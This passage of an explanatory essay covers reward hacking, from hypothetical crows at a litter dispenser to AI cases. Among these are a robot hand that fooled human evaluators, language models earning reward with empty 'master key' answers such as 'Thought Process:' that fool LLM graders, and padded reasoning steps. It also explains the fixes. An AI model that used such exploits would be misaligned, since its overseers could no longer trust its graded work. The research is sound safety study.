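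Under the matching law, a bird using a litter dispenser would end up collecting only pebbles. At the earlier rates, it gets 57 peanuts per hour from litter and 72 from pebbles. If it splits its time evenly, 56 percent of its peanuts come from pebbles, so it should spend 56 percent of its time on them. Pebbles then supply about 61 percent of its peanuts, so it should shift again, and this continues until pebbles take up all its time.

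Real birds would probably stop short of that. *Matching Behavior as a Tradeoff* notes that animals match most consistently in experiments where a reward, once available, stays available until the animal collects it. Checking the poorer option now and then makes sense in those experiments, but a pebble's chance of being accepted doesn't improve while the bird is away. *Entropy-based metrics for predicting choice behavior based on local response to reward* adds that in most studies animals choose the better option less often than the matching law predicts.

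The crow's choice also depends on what it tracks. Litter deposits succeed 95 percent of the time and pebble deposits 10 percent, so a crow that went by its success per deposit would stay with litter. Only a crow sensitive to time or effort would prefer pebbles. Crows don't always choose the most profitable option either. Hamano and colleagues cite earlier research in which Northwestern crows consistently picked larger prey species whether or not these were more profitable.

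The prey-choice model also doesn't hold when an animal can find food faster than it can digest it, according to the crab plover study. A crow that gets a peanut every five seconds would soon be full, and would then have little reason to deposit pebbles and even less to look for butts.

### Why honest deposits make a poor test

A designer would normally test a sensor on the objects birds bring before relying on it. Suppose a sensor accepts 95 percent of litter and 10 percent of stones, and birds deliver 950 pieces of litter and 50 stones during the trial. The sensor accepts about 903 pieces of litter and 5 stones, so 99.4 percent of the objects it accepts are litter.

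Later the birds discover that stones are quicker to collect, and 900 of the next 1,000 objects they bring are stones. The sensor now accepts 95 pieces of litter and 90 stones, so litter makes up only 51 percent of what the machine rewards. The sensor can still tell litter from stones exactly as well as before, but the birds have changed what they bring because of what the machine rewarded.

The sensor's overall accuracy, meaning the share of deposits it correctly accepts or rejects, falls from about 95 percent during the trial to 90.5 percent afterwards. A designer who watched only that figure would see a small drop, even though the machine was now dispensing almost half its peanuts for stones.

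A small trial could fail to show that the sensor accepts stones. If the sensor accepts 10 percent of stones and 100 test deposits include five stones, there is a 59 percent chance that it rejects all five, which gives a measured false-accept rate of zero. To get a useful estimate, the designer has to feed in many stones on purpose.

An average false-accept rate across many kinds of substitute can hide a high rate for one kind. A camera might reject nearly every stone but accept most pale, cigarette-sized twigs. If the test set contained a hundred stones for every twig, the average rate would look excellent. But a bird has no reason to bring substitutes in those proportions. It would settle on twigs, so the machine's performance would depend on the false-accept rate for twigs.

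### A robot hand that seemed to hold a ball

The falconer at Puy du Fou could see that a rook was offering him wood. A person who inspects each deposit should be a better sensor than a scale, but can judge only what is visible. Research that OpenAI and DeepMind published in 2017 provides a well-known example of this limit.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to train AI systems on behaviours that people can recognise but can't easily write a reward for, such as a backflip. A simulated robot starts by moving at random. People watch pairs of one- to two-second video clips and choose the clip that looks closer to the goal. A neural network called the reward predictor learns from these choices to score every moment of behaviour, and a standard learning algorithm trains the robot to maximise the predicted score. These steps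 run at the same time, so people keep judging new clips as the robot improves.

If the predictor's scores for the moments in the first clip add up to R₁ and those in the second to R₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is e^R₁/(e^R₁ + e^R₂). Equal totals give 50 percent, and a lead of one point gives about 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the choices people made. The simulated robot learned its backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

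OpenAI's announcement *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how the same approach went wrong on a grasping task. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it appeared on screen to be holding it. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

OpenAI wrote that such systems can "trick the evaluators", and Krakovna and colleagues later described the agent as having learned to fool the human. The robot did not need to know that anyone was watching. People preferred clips in which the hand seemed to be on the ball, the predictor gave such behaviour high scores, and training produced more of it. Hovering in the right place is presumably also much easier than closing a simulated hand around a ball. It was like an object that is easier to get than the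 real thing and that the dispenser's sensor accepts about as readily.

The evidence for the case is an animation and a few sentences. OpenAI did not report how many runs ended this way or how long the evaluators took to notice, so the case shows that a person's judgment can fail as a sensor, but not how often.

In another test from the same research, Christiano and colleagues trained the predictor only on comparisons from the start of training. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, which led to extremely long rallies. The preferences were correct, since a program generated them from the game's real score. But the predictor was trained only on early play, so its scores were a poor guide to what the agent did later. A litter sensor tested only on the first week's deposits would have the same weakness.

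Collecting comparisons throughout training largely solves the Pong problem, because evaluators then judge the new behaviour correctly and the predictor learns from their judgments. More comparisons would not have helped with the robot hand, because the evaluators needed a better view. From the same camera angle, they would have kept preferring clips in which the hand seemed to hold the ball, and their judgments would have reinforced the predictor's mistake.

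### Empty answers that AI graders accept

Developers now often use a second language model as the sensor, and its grades serve as the reward in training. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a version that looks especially safe. The grader receives the question, the response and a correct reference answer, and only has to judge whether the response matches the reference. The reward is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no.

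The researchers found the flaw when a training run collapsed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 30,000 questions, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the grader. The smaller model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (word fragments). On 5,000 new questions, 94 percent of its responses were just "Thought Process:", and most of the rest were similar phrases such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." None of these responses contained an answer, but the grader marked about 90 percent of them correct.

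The time terms drop out of the substitution condition here. Collecting litter takes a crow time, but this model earned its reward per response, whatever the length. An empty response is therefore the better choice whenever its chance of being accepted is higher than the chance that a genuine attempt, right or wrong, earns the reward. With a grader that accepted about 90 percent of empty responses, the model could gain by not answering unless it could solve more than 90 percent of the questions. It may have found the trick just by stopping early, since ordinary solutions often begin with phrases like these.

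Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of graders on ten such responses, which they call "master keys". Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six were words or phrases that introduce a solution, including "Solution" in four languages. The researchers submitted each key as the answer to thousands of questions from five collections, ranging from school arithmetic to general science, and any acceptance was an error.

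They also tested the graders in the usual ways. They measured agreement with human graders on 500 ordinary responses using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and accuracy on VerifyBench, a public set of grading problems that people had checked. The table gives results for five of the graders, including Master-RM-7B, which the researchers retrained themselves.

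| Grader | Agreement with people (kappa) | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Master keys accepted, average | Master keys accepted, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 0.81 | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.90 | 94.5% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The ordinary tests reveal almost nothing about how a grader handles empty answers. Qwen2.5-72B agrees with people nearly as well as Master-RM-7B does, but accepts master keys hundreds of times as often. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B does worse than the 72B model on both ordinary tests but is much harder to exploit. Only empty responses could have revealed the weakness, and the 500 responses presumably included few or none, because they came from a model that was trying to answer the questions. During the collapsed run,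 nearly all the responses were empty.

Acceptance rates vary widely by key and subject. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 12.4 percent of the master keys overall, but it marked a blank space correct on 57.7 percent of the problems in MATH, a high-school mathematics collection, and on none of the questions in a general collection. The higher rate would apply to a model trained on mathematics with Claude 4 Sonnet as its grader. All these graders date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

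Zhao and colleagues suggest that the largest Qwen models may have done poorly because they solved the question themselves and then checked whether their own answer matched the reference, instead of checking the response. If so, a model would accept any response whenever it solved the problem correctly, even if the response was just a colon. As a partial test, the researchers removed the question from the grader's instructions, so that the grader could only compare the response with the reference. Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance of master keys fell from 87.6 percent to zero on the school arithmetic questions and from 78.7 to 2.8 percent on the high-school mathematics. These results fit the explanation well, but on open-ended reasoning questions the rate fell only from 62.3 to 50.1 percent, so there must be another cause there as well.

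Having the grader reason step by step and taking a majority vote over five attempts did not reliably reduce acceptance. With Qwen2.5-72B as the grader, acceptance fell from 51.4 to 5.3 percent on the general collection but rose from 87.6 to 95.5 percent on school arithmetic.

Retraining worked much better. The researchers took 20,000 solutions written by another model, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these fragments as wrong. They trained Master-RM-7B on the fragments together with 160,000 ordinary grading examples. The new grader rejected nearly all of the ten master keys even though none of them appeared in the fragments, so it had learned something more general than a list of banned phrases. It was no worse at grading ordinary answers.

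It is harder to say how general this result is, because the ten keys closely resemble the fragments. Zhao and colleagues suggest that phrases from the end of a solution, such as a model's claim to have checked its work, might also mislead graders, but they leave that for future research. New keys are also easy to find. The researchers searched about 1.5 million short texts for phrases similar to the known ones, and GPT-4o accepted one of the results, "Let's do this step by step.", as correct on half of the school arithmetic questions. That search covered only close variants of three phrases, whereas a model in training can try any text it can produce.

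## Payout rules that reward splitting, padding and repetition

A dispenser that accepts only litter can still reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose it releases one peanut for each piece. A crow that tears a paper bag into ten scraps can then earn ten peanuts for clearing away one bag. The fault lies in the payout rule, because the sensor correctly identifies each scrap as litter.

### When splitting or merging pays

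Let f(x) be the reward for a single deposit of size x. Size can mean weight, area or any other quantity that adds up when a bird puts two objects together. A bird that has found an object of size a + b can deliver it whole or tear it in two. Splitting pays when

f(a) + f(b) > f(a + b)

If the sign points the other way, a bird with two objects does better to merge them into one deposit.

A flat reward of one peanut per piece favours splitting at any size, because two pieces earn two peanuts and the whole earns one. Any rule where the reward grows more slowly than the size also favours splitting. If the reward is the square root of the weight in grams, two 1 g scraps earn 2 and a single 2 g piece earns about 1.4. If the reward is the square of the weight, the scraps still earn 2 but the single piece earns 4, so the rule favours merging.

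A rule that gives more for larger deposits and never favours splitting or merging has to be linear, meaning that the reward is a fixed multiple of the size. If f(x) is the reward for x grams and neither splitting nor merging ever increases the total, then f(a) + f(b) = f(a + b) for every a and b. So n equal pieces earn n times as much as one, and an nth of a gram earns an nth of what a gram earns. This gives f(x) = f(1) × x whenever x is a whole number or a fraction. Any other size, such as √2 grams, lies between fractions as close to it as we like. Since f increases with size, the reward lies between theirs, so it must also be f(1) × x.

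A real machine dispenses whole peanuts, so it has to round. Suppose the designer intends one peanut per 5 g. If the machine rounds each deposit down, two 4 g deposits earn nothing, while a single 8 g deposit earns one peanut, so the bird gains by merging objects. If it rounds up, an 8 g object earns two peanuts, but eight 1 g scraps of the same object earn eight. A machine can avoid both problems by keeping a running total and releasing a peanut each time the total reaches another multiple of 5 g. The 8 g object then earns one peanut and leaves 3 g towards the next, however the bird divides it.

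These conditions leave out effort. If the bird needs more than k extra peanuts to make tearing an object and taking the extra trip worthwhile, it gains from splitting only when f(a) + f(b) − f(a + b) is greater than k. Effort also matters under a linear rule. When the payout is proportional to weight, a 15 g drinks can earns as much as 75 cigarette butts at 0.2 g each, and a crow can carry the can in one trip. The bird would have no reason to crush cans together or tear them up, but it would leave the butts on the ground.

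### Kelly's paper and von Koenigswald's fossils

The most famous case of splitting is that of Kelly, a dolphin at Marine Life Oceanarium in Gulfport, Mississippi. For *Kelly, the Sassy Dolphin*, Eveleth interviewed Tim Hoffland, who became director of training there in 1991 and worked with Kelly for 15 years. Trainers gave the dolphins fish for bringing them trash that visitors dropped in the pool, and every piece earned the same amount. When no trainer was around, Kelly began hiding trash under a rock, and she later brought it to the trainers in small pieces.

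Soundings' *Why dolphins are deep thinkers* gives the widely repeated version of the story, set at the Institute for Marine Mammal Studies, also in Mississippi. Kelly hid paper under the rock, tore off a piece when a trainer passed, got a fish, and went back to tear off another.

There is better evidence that Kelly hoarded garbage than that Kelly tore it into pieces. Hoffland recalled that the other dolphins searched the pool while Kelly often went straight to the bottom, and that the staff found a pile of garbage under the rocks when they drained the pool to replace some glass. Eveleth is vaguer about the tearing, mentioning small pieces but not how Kelly got them. Neither version gives a count of pieces or fish.

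Eveleth suggests that Kelly planned ahead, put off a reward to get more later, and knew to hide the scheme from her trainers. Ted Turner, who ran the dolphin attraction in the Bahamas where Kelly later lived, rejected such readings and explained her behaviour by what trainers had reinforced. Splitting fits his explanation easily, because wet paper tears, and a dolphin that gets a fish for a scrap still has the rest of the sheet to trade for more. Hoarding is harder to explain this way, because a dolphin gets no fish when it hides something. But according to Soundings, the trainers had taught all the dolphins to hold on to litter until a trainer came, and a rock may have been a convenient place to keep it.

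Kelly's scheme made the trainers hand out more fish and left litter in the pool for longer. If she tore a sheet of paper into ten pieces, they gave her ten fish instead of one, and the last piece stayed in the water until she had traded the other nine.

People supposedly did something similar with fossils. Between 1937 and 1941, the palaeontologist Ralph von Koenigswald collected remains of early humans at Sangiran in Java. In the popular story, he offered local collectors ten cents for every piece of bone, then found that they were smashing large pieces into small ones. *Von Koenigswald, Gustav Heinrich Ralph*, an encyclopedia biography, lists three fragmented skulls, five jaw fragments and numerous teeth among the finds. These fragments are consistent with the story but only weak evidence for it, because fossils also break in the ground.

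If the story is true, splitting did more damage in Java than in Gulfport. Torn paper is as easy to throw away as a whole sheet, but a smashed skull has lost information. A higher price for a complete skull would help only up to a point. At ten cents a piece and 50 cents for the whole, a collector still gains by breaking a skull into six or more pieces. Payment by weight would remove the reason to smash it without giving anyone a reason to be careful. A whole skull is worth more to a palaeontologist than all its fragments, so the payout should rise faster than size, making one large piece earn more than the same piece broken up. Payment in proportion to size suits litter because the value of clearing litter is roughly proportional to the amount.

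### Payment by weight and the giant nail

Rewarding deposits by weight removes the reason to tear them up but creates a reason to make them heavier. At one peanut per 5 g, a 15 g can earns three peanuts, but a crow that scoops 85 g of wet sand into it earns 20. This is padding, which means adding easily obtained material to a genuine deposit to raise its measured size. Under a linear rule, a gram of sand earns as much as a gram of aluminium, so padding is worthwhile whenever sand takes less effort per gram. A camera that recognises cans would not necessarily help, because the padded object is still a can.

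The standard illustration of both faults is the story of a Soviet nail factory that made huge quantities of tiny nails when planners set its quota by number, and a few enormous ones when they changed the quota to weight. The giant nail is satire, and appeared hanging from a crane in a cartoon, apparently from 1954, in the state-sanctioned humour magazine Krokodil. A worker asks who needs such a nail, and the boss replies that it doesn't matter because they have fulfilled the plan. In 1957 Newsweek reported a milder version as fact, about a factory on the Volga that switched from small nails to large ones and had never made medium nails because neither quota rewarded them. Nobody seems to have found firm evidence of that factory, and the report may have grown out of the joke.

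The problem behind the joke was real. Accounts of Soviet planning describe a maker of chemical equipment that avoided switching to better models because they were lighter and the plan measured output by weight. They also describe a shoe factory that made 100,000 pairs of boys' shoes, instead of men's shoes in a range of sizes, because its output was counted in pairs and it could get more of them out of its allotted leather. A weight quota gives a factory no such reason to make small things, but it rewards heavy designs, and heavy goods may also take less labour per tonne.

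### Bonuses that an agent can earn in a circle

Splitting and padding increase the reward from a single object. An agent can also earn the same reward repeatedly by returning to an earlier state. Chasey's pigeons did this on a small scale when they put cat food from the machine back into it. In reinforcement learning, this often happens when a designer rewards an agent for entering a good state but doesn't penalize it for leaving.

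Most training methods count a later reward for less than an early one. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward that arrives t steps from now is worth 0.99^t of its face value. Suppose that finishing a task pays 10 and takes 20 steps. It is worth 10 × 0.99^20, or about 8.2, at the start. Now suppose that the agent can instead go round a loop that pays a bonus of 1 every four steps. Continuing forever is worth

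0.99^4 + 0.99^8 + 0.99^12 + … = 0.99^4/(1 − 0.99^4) ≈ 24.4

so the loop is worth about three times as much as finishing. The agent doesn't have to circle for very long to come out ahead, because 11 laps, or 44 steps, are already worth more than 8.2. The designer could lower the bonus, but finishing wins only if each lap pays less than about 0.34. Raising the prize for finishing to 30 would also work in this example. If finishing took 100 steps, however, the prize would have to be about 67.

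Designers add bonuses like this because an agent rewarded only at the goal may never reach it by chance, and then it has nothing to learn from. Giving extra reward along the way, known as reward shaping, resembles early training for Klein's machine, in which crows got peanuts long before they had delivered anything.

The best-known failure comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), which trained a simulated rider to balance on a bicycle and then to reach a goal 1,000 metres away. The rider earned a bonus for moving towards the goal and lost nothing for moving away, so it could collect the bonus by circling instead of reaching the goal. According to *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026), *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) used the bicycle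 as its example of this kind of bonus.

Suppose the bicycle earns one point for each metre it moves closer to the goal and loses nothing for moving away. Riding straight to a goal 1,000 metres away earns 1,000 points. Riding in a circle with a radius of 30 metres brings the bicycle 60 metres closer during one half of each lap and takes it 60 metres further away during the other half. Each lap therefore earns 60 points, and 17 laps earn more than riding straight to the goal.

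Riding the circle earns only about a third as much per metre as riding the straight line, so a skilled rider in a hurry would do better to head for the goal first. A beginner may find the circle easier. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give a different account, in which the bonus is for balancing and can be earned without any progress. In that account, the rider keeps circling because turning towards the goal risks a fall. The published bicycle agent eventually learned both to balance and to reach the goal.

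Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested a progress bonus of this kind in two small mazes. The agent starts in one corner of a nine-by-nine grid and has 324 steps to reach the opposite corner by passing through a single opening in a wall or a strip of lava. It sees only the cells near it. The reward for reaching the goal is at most 1 and is smaller for slower finishes. Touching lava ends the attempt with no reward. The bonus was given for every move that shortened the straight-line distance to the goal, with no penalty for moves that lengthened it.

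Stepping back and forth between two neighbouring cells takes six actions, including the turns, and each round earns a bonus of up to 0.118. If the agent repeats this forever, the bonuses total about 2.0 at a discount factor of 0.99, which is more than it can get for reaching the goal. The agent did not learn to reach the goal in any of the 20 runs with the bonus, and in nearly every final test it went round in a loop.

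### Extra reward that cancels along any path

Ng and colleagues worked out which extra rewards avoid this problem. Their theorem covers tasks in which an agent moves from state to state, receives a reward for each move, and discounts later rewards by γ. A policy is a rule for choosing what to do in each state, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. For every move from s to s′, the designer then adds

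F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the ordinary reward. The theorem holds that this leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever potentials the designer chooses.

To prove it, follow an agent through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its extra reward, discounted to the start, is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁), and the second, once multiplied out, contains −γΦ(s₁). These cancel, as do the two terms in Φ(s₂), and so on along the path. After T moves the only terms left are

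γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the task ends in a state whose potential is zero, the first of these terms is zero. If the task never ends, γ^T shrinks towards zero, and so does the term, as long as the potentials are bounded. Either way the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. This holds for every path, so it also holds on average when chance affects where the agent goes. The extra reward therefore changes the value of every policy by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best.

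*Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) proves the same result without following a path. It shows that shaping lowers the value of taking an action in a state and then acting as well as possible, and that the reduction is Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in that state, the best action doesn't change.

In the earlier loop, the agent got 1 for entering a good state. If that state instead has a potential of 1 and every other state has a potential of 0, the agent earns 0.99 for entering it and loses 1 for leaving it on the next step. Discounted back to the moment of entry, that loss is 0.99, so the two cancel and each lap earns nothing. Finishing is still worth 8.2, so it is now the better choice. A weighing machine with a running total relies on the same kind of cancellation. Each deposit earns the difference between the peanuts due after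 it and the peanuts due before it, so the total payout depends only on the total weight.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is harmless, but any other kind of extra reward will, in some tasks, make a worse policy score highest. A designer who knows more about the task may still be able to use a different bonus safely. The usual alternative is to give each bonus only once. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a one-time milestone bonus stops the agent from collecting it repeatedly but can still change which route the agent prefers. For example, if finishing directly is worth 8.2, a one-time bonus of 3 is enough to make a detour attractive.

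*Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) describes such a compromise. The agent moved through a network of street photographs and got early rewards near its goal, rising from zero at 200 metres away to the full goal reward at 100 metres. To keep it from collecting these rewards repeatedly around the goal, the researchers gave them only once per location, and only if the agent was getting closer. A longer route could still earn slightly more than a short one, so they left the early rewards out of their reported results.

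### Where the guarantee stops

The cancellation depends on how a task ends. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that when episodes are finite, every final state must have a potential of zero. If a dead end two moves away has a potential of 5 and the discount is 0.99, the leftover term adds 5 × 0.99², or about 4.9, to the value of going there. A time limit can leave a similar remainder because it may stop the agent in any state. In the maze experiment, which used the same discount, the remainder after 324 steps was at most about 4 percent of the largest potential.

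The theorem is also about the best policy, which an agent in training has not yet found. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested potentials as well as the flawed bonus in the two mazes. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and the other used the length of the shortest route around walls and lava. The table gives averages over ten runs of each kind, with the agent seeing a seven-by-seven area.

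| Extra reward | Final success, wall maze | Final success, lava maze | Early attempts ending in lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 76% | 22.5% |
| Progress bonus with no charge for retreating | 0% | 0% | 7.7% |
| Potential from straight-line distance | 97% | 61% | 53.3% |
| Potential from shortest route | 98% | 93% | 28.9% |

The straight-line potential and the flawed bonus use the same information about distance, so penalizing retreats made the difference between learning and complete failure in the wall maze. In the lava maze, the straight-line potential was not clearly better than no extra reward. Its lower success rate could be due to chance, since results varied a lot between runs. The shortest-route potential helped because it led the agent through the opening, which the agent often failed to find without extra reward.

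The deaths can be explained by the potential, which was −1 at the start and rose towards 0 at the goal, but was also set to 0 in lava by the rule for final states. Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava therefore raised the straight-line potential from −0.5 to 0 and earned an immediate 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. The extra rewards still add up to the same total over a whole attempt, so dying is never the best policy, but an agent that has barely begun to learn may respond to the immediate gain. This would matter much more for a real robot than for a simulated one.

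Another failure appeared with a smaller, five-by-five field of view. Three of ten runs with the shortest-route potential never learned the wall maze, while every run without extra reward learned it. In the failed runs, the agent went round in loops. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected a small per-step bonus that comes from discounting negative potentials. They shifted the potentials so that standing still brought a penalty instead, but two of ten new runs still failed, so the cause remains unknown.

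### Language models paid by the step

Developers have made the same counting mistake with language models. A model that solves mathematics problems writes out its reasoning in steps. A second model, called a process reward model, scores each step from 0 to 1 for correctness. When developers add up these scores to encourage good reasoning, they also reward the first model for writing more steps.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, with a reward of 5 points for a correct final answer plus the sum of the scores for each step. In one sample, the task was to find the tenth term of a number sequence. The model began with vague steps such as "Find known numbers", which scored between 0.93 and 0.98, then added steps with no content, some only a word or an emoji. The empty steps shown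 in the paper scored between 0.12 and 0.20, and the whole response earned 146.42 points.

The process reward model rated the empty steps as poor, which was roughly right, but a poor score was still a positive number. At 0.15 per step, 34 empty steps earn more than a correct answer. Before this training, the model solved 24.9 percent of problems in MATH, the high-school collection. Rewarding correct answers alone raised this to 30.6 percent, but adding the step scores to the reward lowered it to 11.2 percent after one pass through the training questions, and performance deteriorated further after that.

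A fixed penalty per step doesn't reliably solve the problem, because any step that scores above the penalty still raises the total. In tests on artificially padded solutions, Gao and colleagues found that the padded version could still score higher than the original under such a penalty. One of their remedies, Clip, subtracts a threshold from each score and caps the result at zero, so no extra step can raise the total. With a threshold of 0.5, for instance, a step that scores 0.95 adds nothing, and an empty step that scores 0.15 lowers the total by 0.35.

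Their other remedy, Delta, uses cancellation. Each step earns its own score minus the score of the next one, except that the second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last earns nothing beyond the reward for a correct answer. If the scores are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the total is

(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + … = r₁

whether the solution has ten steps or a thousand. Delta isn't quite the potential-based form, because the model writes the first step itself and can therefore influence r₁. It still removed the reward for padding. Accuracy was 30.7 percent with Delta and 31.4 percent with both remedies combined. That is only slightly better than rewarding correct answers alone, so the main benefit was to make the step scores harmless. These were small models from 2024, and Gao and colleagues did not test larger ones.

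A rule that overcorrects for splitting can reward merging steps. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a training method that compared each response with others to the same question and in effect subtracted their average step reward once for every step. Of two responses with the same total score, the one with more steps lost more. The model eventually wrote its whole solution as a single step, so its reasoning could no longer be checked step by step. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites several studies in which models added many correct but unnecessary steps or used very few, without getting more answers right.

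### The boat that never finished

Neither cancellation nor a linear count helps if the base reward, the one the designer had before adding any extras, is wrong. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would understand the aim as finishing quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress round the course. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect how well an agent raced.

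The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared some time after a boat knocked them over. It circled there and timed its laps to hit the targets just as they came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the game counted every target correctly, and the agent scored on average 20 percent more than human players. According to OpenAI, no boat could score as much by completing the course normally.

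In OpenAI's account, the points for hitting targets were the agent's base reward. Krakovna and colleagues instead treat them as a badly designed shaping reward, which changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. That diagnosis would be right if the agent had also been rewarded for finishing and the targets were there only to help it learn. The designer could then replace the points with a potential based on progress round the course, and circling would earn nothing. But if the points were the base reward, adding a potential would have left circling in the lagoon as the best policy because, by the theorem, a potential does not change how the base reward ranks policies. OpenAI would have had to change the base reward itself.

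## Paying to remove something the agent can produce

Even with a perfect sensor and linear rewards, a litter dispenser can also encourage the wrong behavior. It rewards crows for delivering litter, but its owner wants less litter on the ground. Deliveries achieve this only if the birds take the litter from the ground. A crow that pulls ten wrappers out of a bin and delivers them earns ten peanuts without making the ground any cleaner. If it drops another five on the way, the ground gets dirtier. Crows tipping out bins for peanuts is a common joke about these machines, but there seems to be no recorded case.

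The standard example in AI is a robot vacuum cleaner that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig describe in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Its score is the amount of dirt it picks up in an eight-hour shift, so it can get the highest score by cleaning up the dirt, dumping it on the floor and cleaning it up again. Suppose the room contains 100 g of dirt and the robot picks up 100 g an hour. If it cleans the room once, it scores 100 g and sits idle for seven hours. If it keeps dumping the dirt, and dumping takes no time, it can score 800 g, but the floor is dirty for most of the shift. Russell and Norvig suggest rewarding it for a clean floor instead.

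The robot already has a bag full of dirt, so it can produce more without spending anything. People paid to remove something usually have to spend money to produce more of it, so they may start honestly and only later begin producing it.

### When breeding becomes cheaper than hunting

Suppose a city pays a bounty of 1.00 for each dead rat. Breeding a rat costs 0.40. Catching a wild one costs 0.20 × 1000/N, where N is the number of wild rats left, because rats are harder to find when there are fewer of them. Each hunter has time to deliver only a limited number of rats a week, so a hunter earns the most by supplying whichever kind brings more profit per rat.

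| Wild rats left | Cost of catching one | Profit on a wild rat | Profit on a bred rat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 800 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 500 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 400 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

At first the hunters kill rats, as the city wants. Once the rat population N falls to 500, they switch to breeding. If they couldn't breed rats, they would keep hunting until only 200 were left.

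Wild rats also reproduce. If their number, N, grows by 10 percent a year, hunting becomes slightly more profitable than breeding whenever N rises above 500, and the hunters catch the surplus. Suppose they deliver 1,000 rats a year in total. About 50 are wild and 950 come from cages. The city then spends 1,000 a year to remove 50 wild rats, or 20 for each, while its count of dead rats looks as good as ever.

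No flat bounty can get the wild population below 500 in this example. The hunters get the same bounty for either kind of rat, so they switch to breeding when the cost of catching a wild rat, 200/N, reaches the 0.40 cost of breeding one, however large the bounty is. A bounty below 0.40 would make breeding unprofitable, but the hunters would then give up sooner, with about 667 wild rats left at a bounty of 0.30. If breeding cost 0.15, the hunters would breed from the first day.

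Now suppose the city finds out and cancels the bounty when the breeders hold 600 rats. The animals are now worthless and still have to be fed. If the breeders kill them, the city is left with 500 wild rats, and at 10 percent growth a year the population takes a little over seven years to return to 1,000. If the breeders open the cages and the rats survive, the city has 1,100, more than it had before the bounty.

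Hunters can also bring animals in from elsewhere. The calculation is the same, except that they pay to buy and transport the animals instead of breeding them.

### The cobras of Delhi and the rats of Hanoi

Economists call this kind of backfiring the cobra effect, a name the German economist Horst Siebert popularised with his book *Der Kobra-Effekt* (2001). In the story behind the name, the colonial government in Delhi offered a bounty for cobras, so people began to farm them. When the government found out and stopped paying, the farmers released their snakes, leaving Delhi with more cobras than before.

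The cobra story follows the same steps as the rat example, but there is very little evidence for it. The finance professor Vikas Mehrotra told it in a 2012 episode of the podcast Freakonomics, attributing the scheme to "the British governor, or whoever". Mehrotra gave no date and mentioned no document, and popular retellings are generally no more specific. Cobras are also more dangerous to breed than rats, so the bounty would presumably have had to be large.

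Michael Vann, a historian at Sacramento State University, prefers to call it the rat effect, because there are archival records of a rat bounty in Hanoi. The French colonial government had built sewers under the city's European quarter, where rats multiplied and came up through the toilets. *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, Made in China Journal's interview with Vann about his 2018 book on the episode, explains that this happened during a worldwide plague pandemic. The authorities first hired Vietnamese exterminators. In files on sewers in the French national archives, Vann found a list of the rats they killed each day in the spring and summer of 1902. They killed 7,442 on 19 May and a maximum of 20,114 on 12 June. Saigoneer's *The Great Hanoi Rat Massacre* gives almost the same maximum, 20,112, but dates it to 21 June and describes the records as disorganised and incomplete.

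Even these numbers made no visible difference to the rat population, so the authorities offered the public a bounty of one cent per rat, with the tail as proof. Thousands of tails arrived at city hall. A few months later, according to Vann, a health official found a rat farm just outside the city limits, where people were raising rats and cutting off their tails to claim the bounty.

The most precise figures cover the exterminators' work before the public bounty, so they don't measure farming. In the podcast, Vann doesn't say how many farms there were or estimate how many tails came from them, and doesn't mention farmers releasing their rats when the payments stopped. Hanoi is therefore good evidence that people will breed a pest for a bounty, but not that a bounty can leave a city with more pests than it had before.

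Accepting tails as proof made cheating easier, because a tail shows that someone once had a rat, but not that the rat was wild or even that it is dead.

### The pigs of Fort Benning

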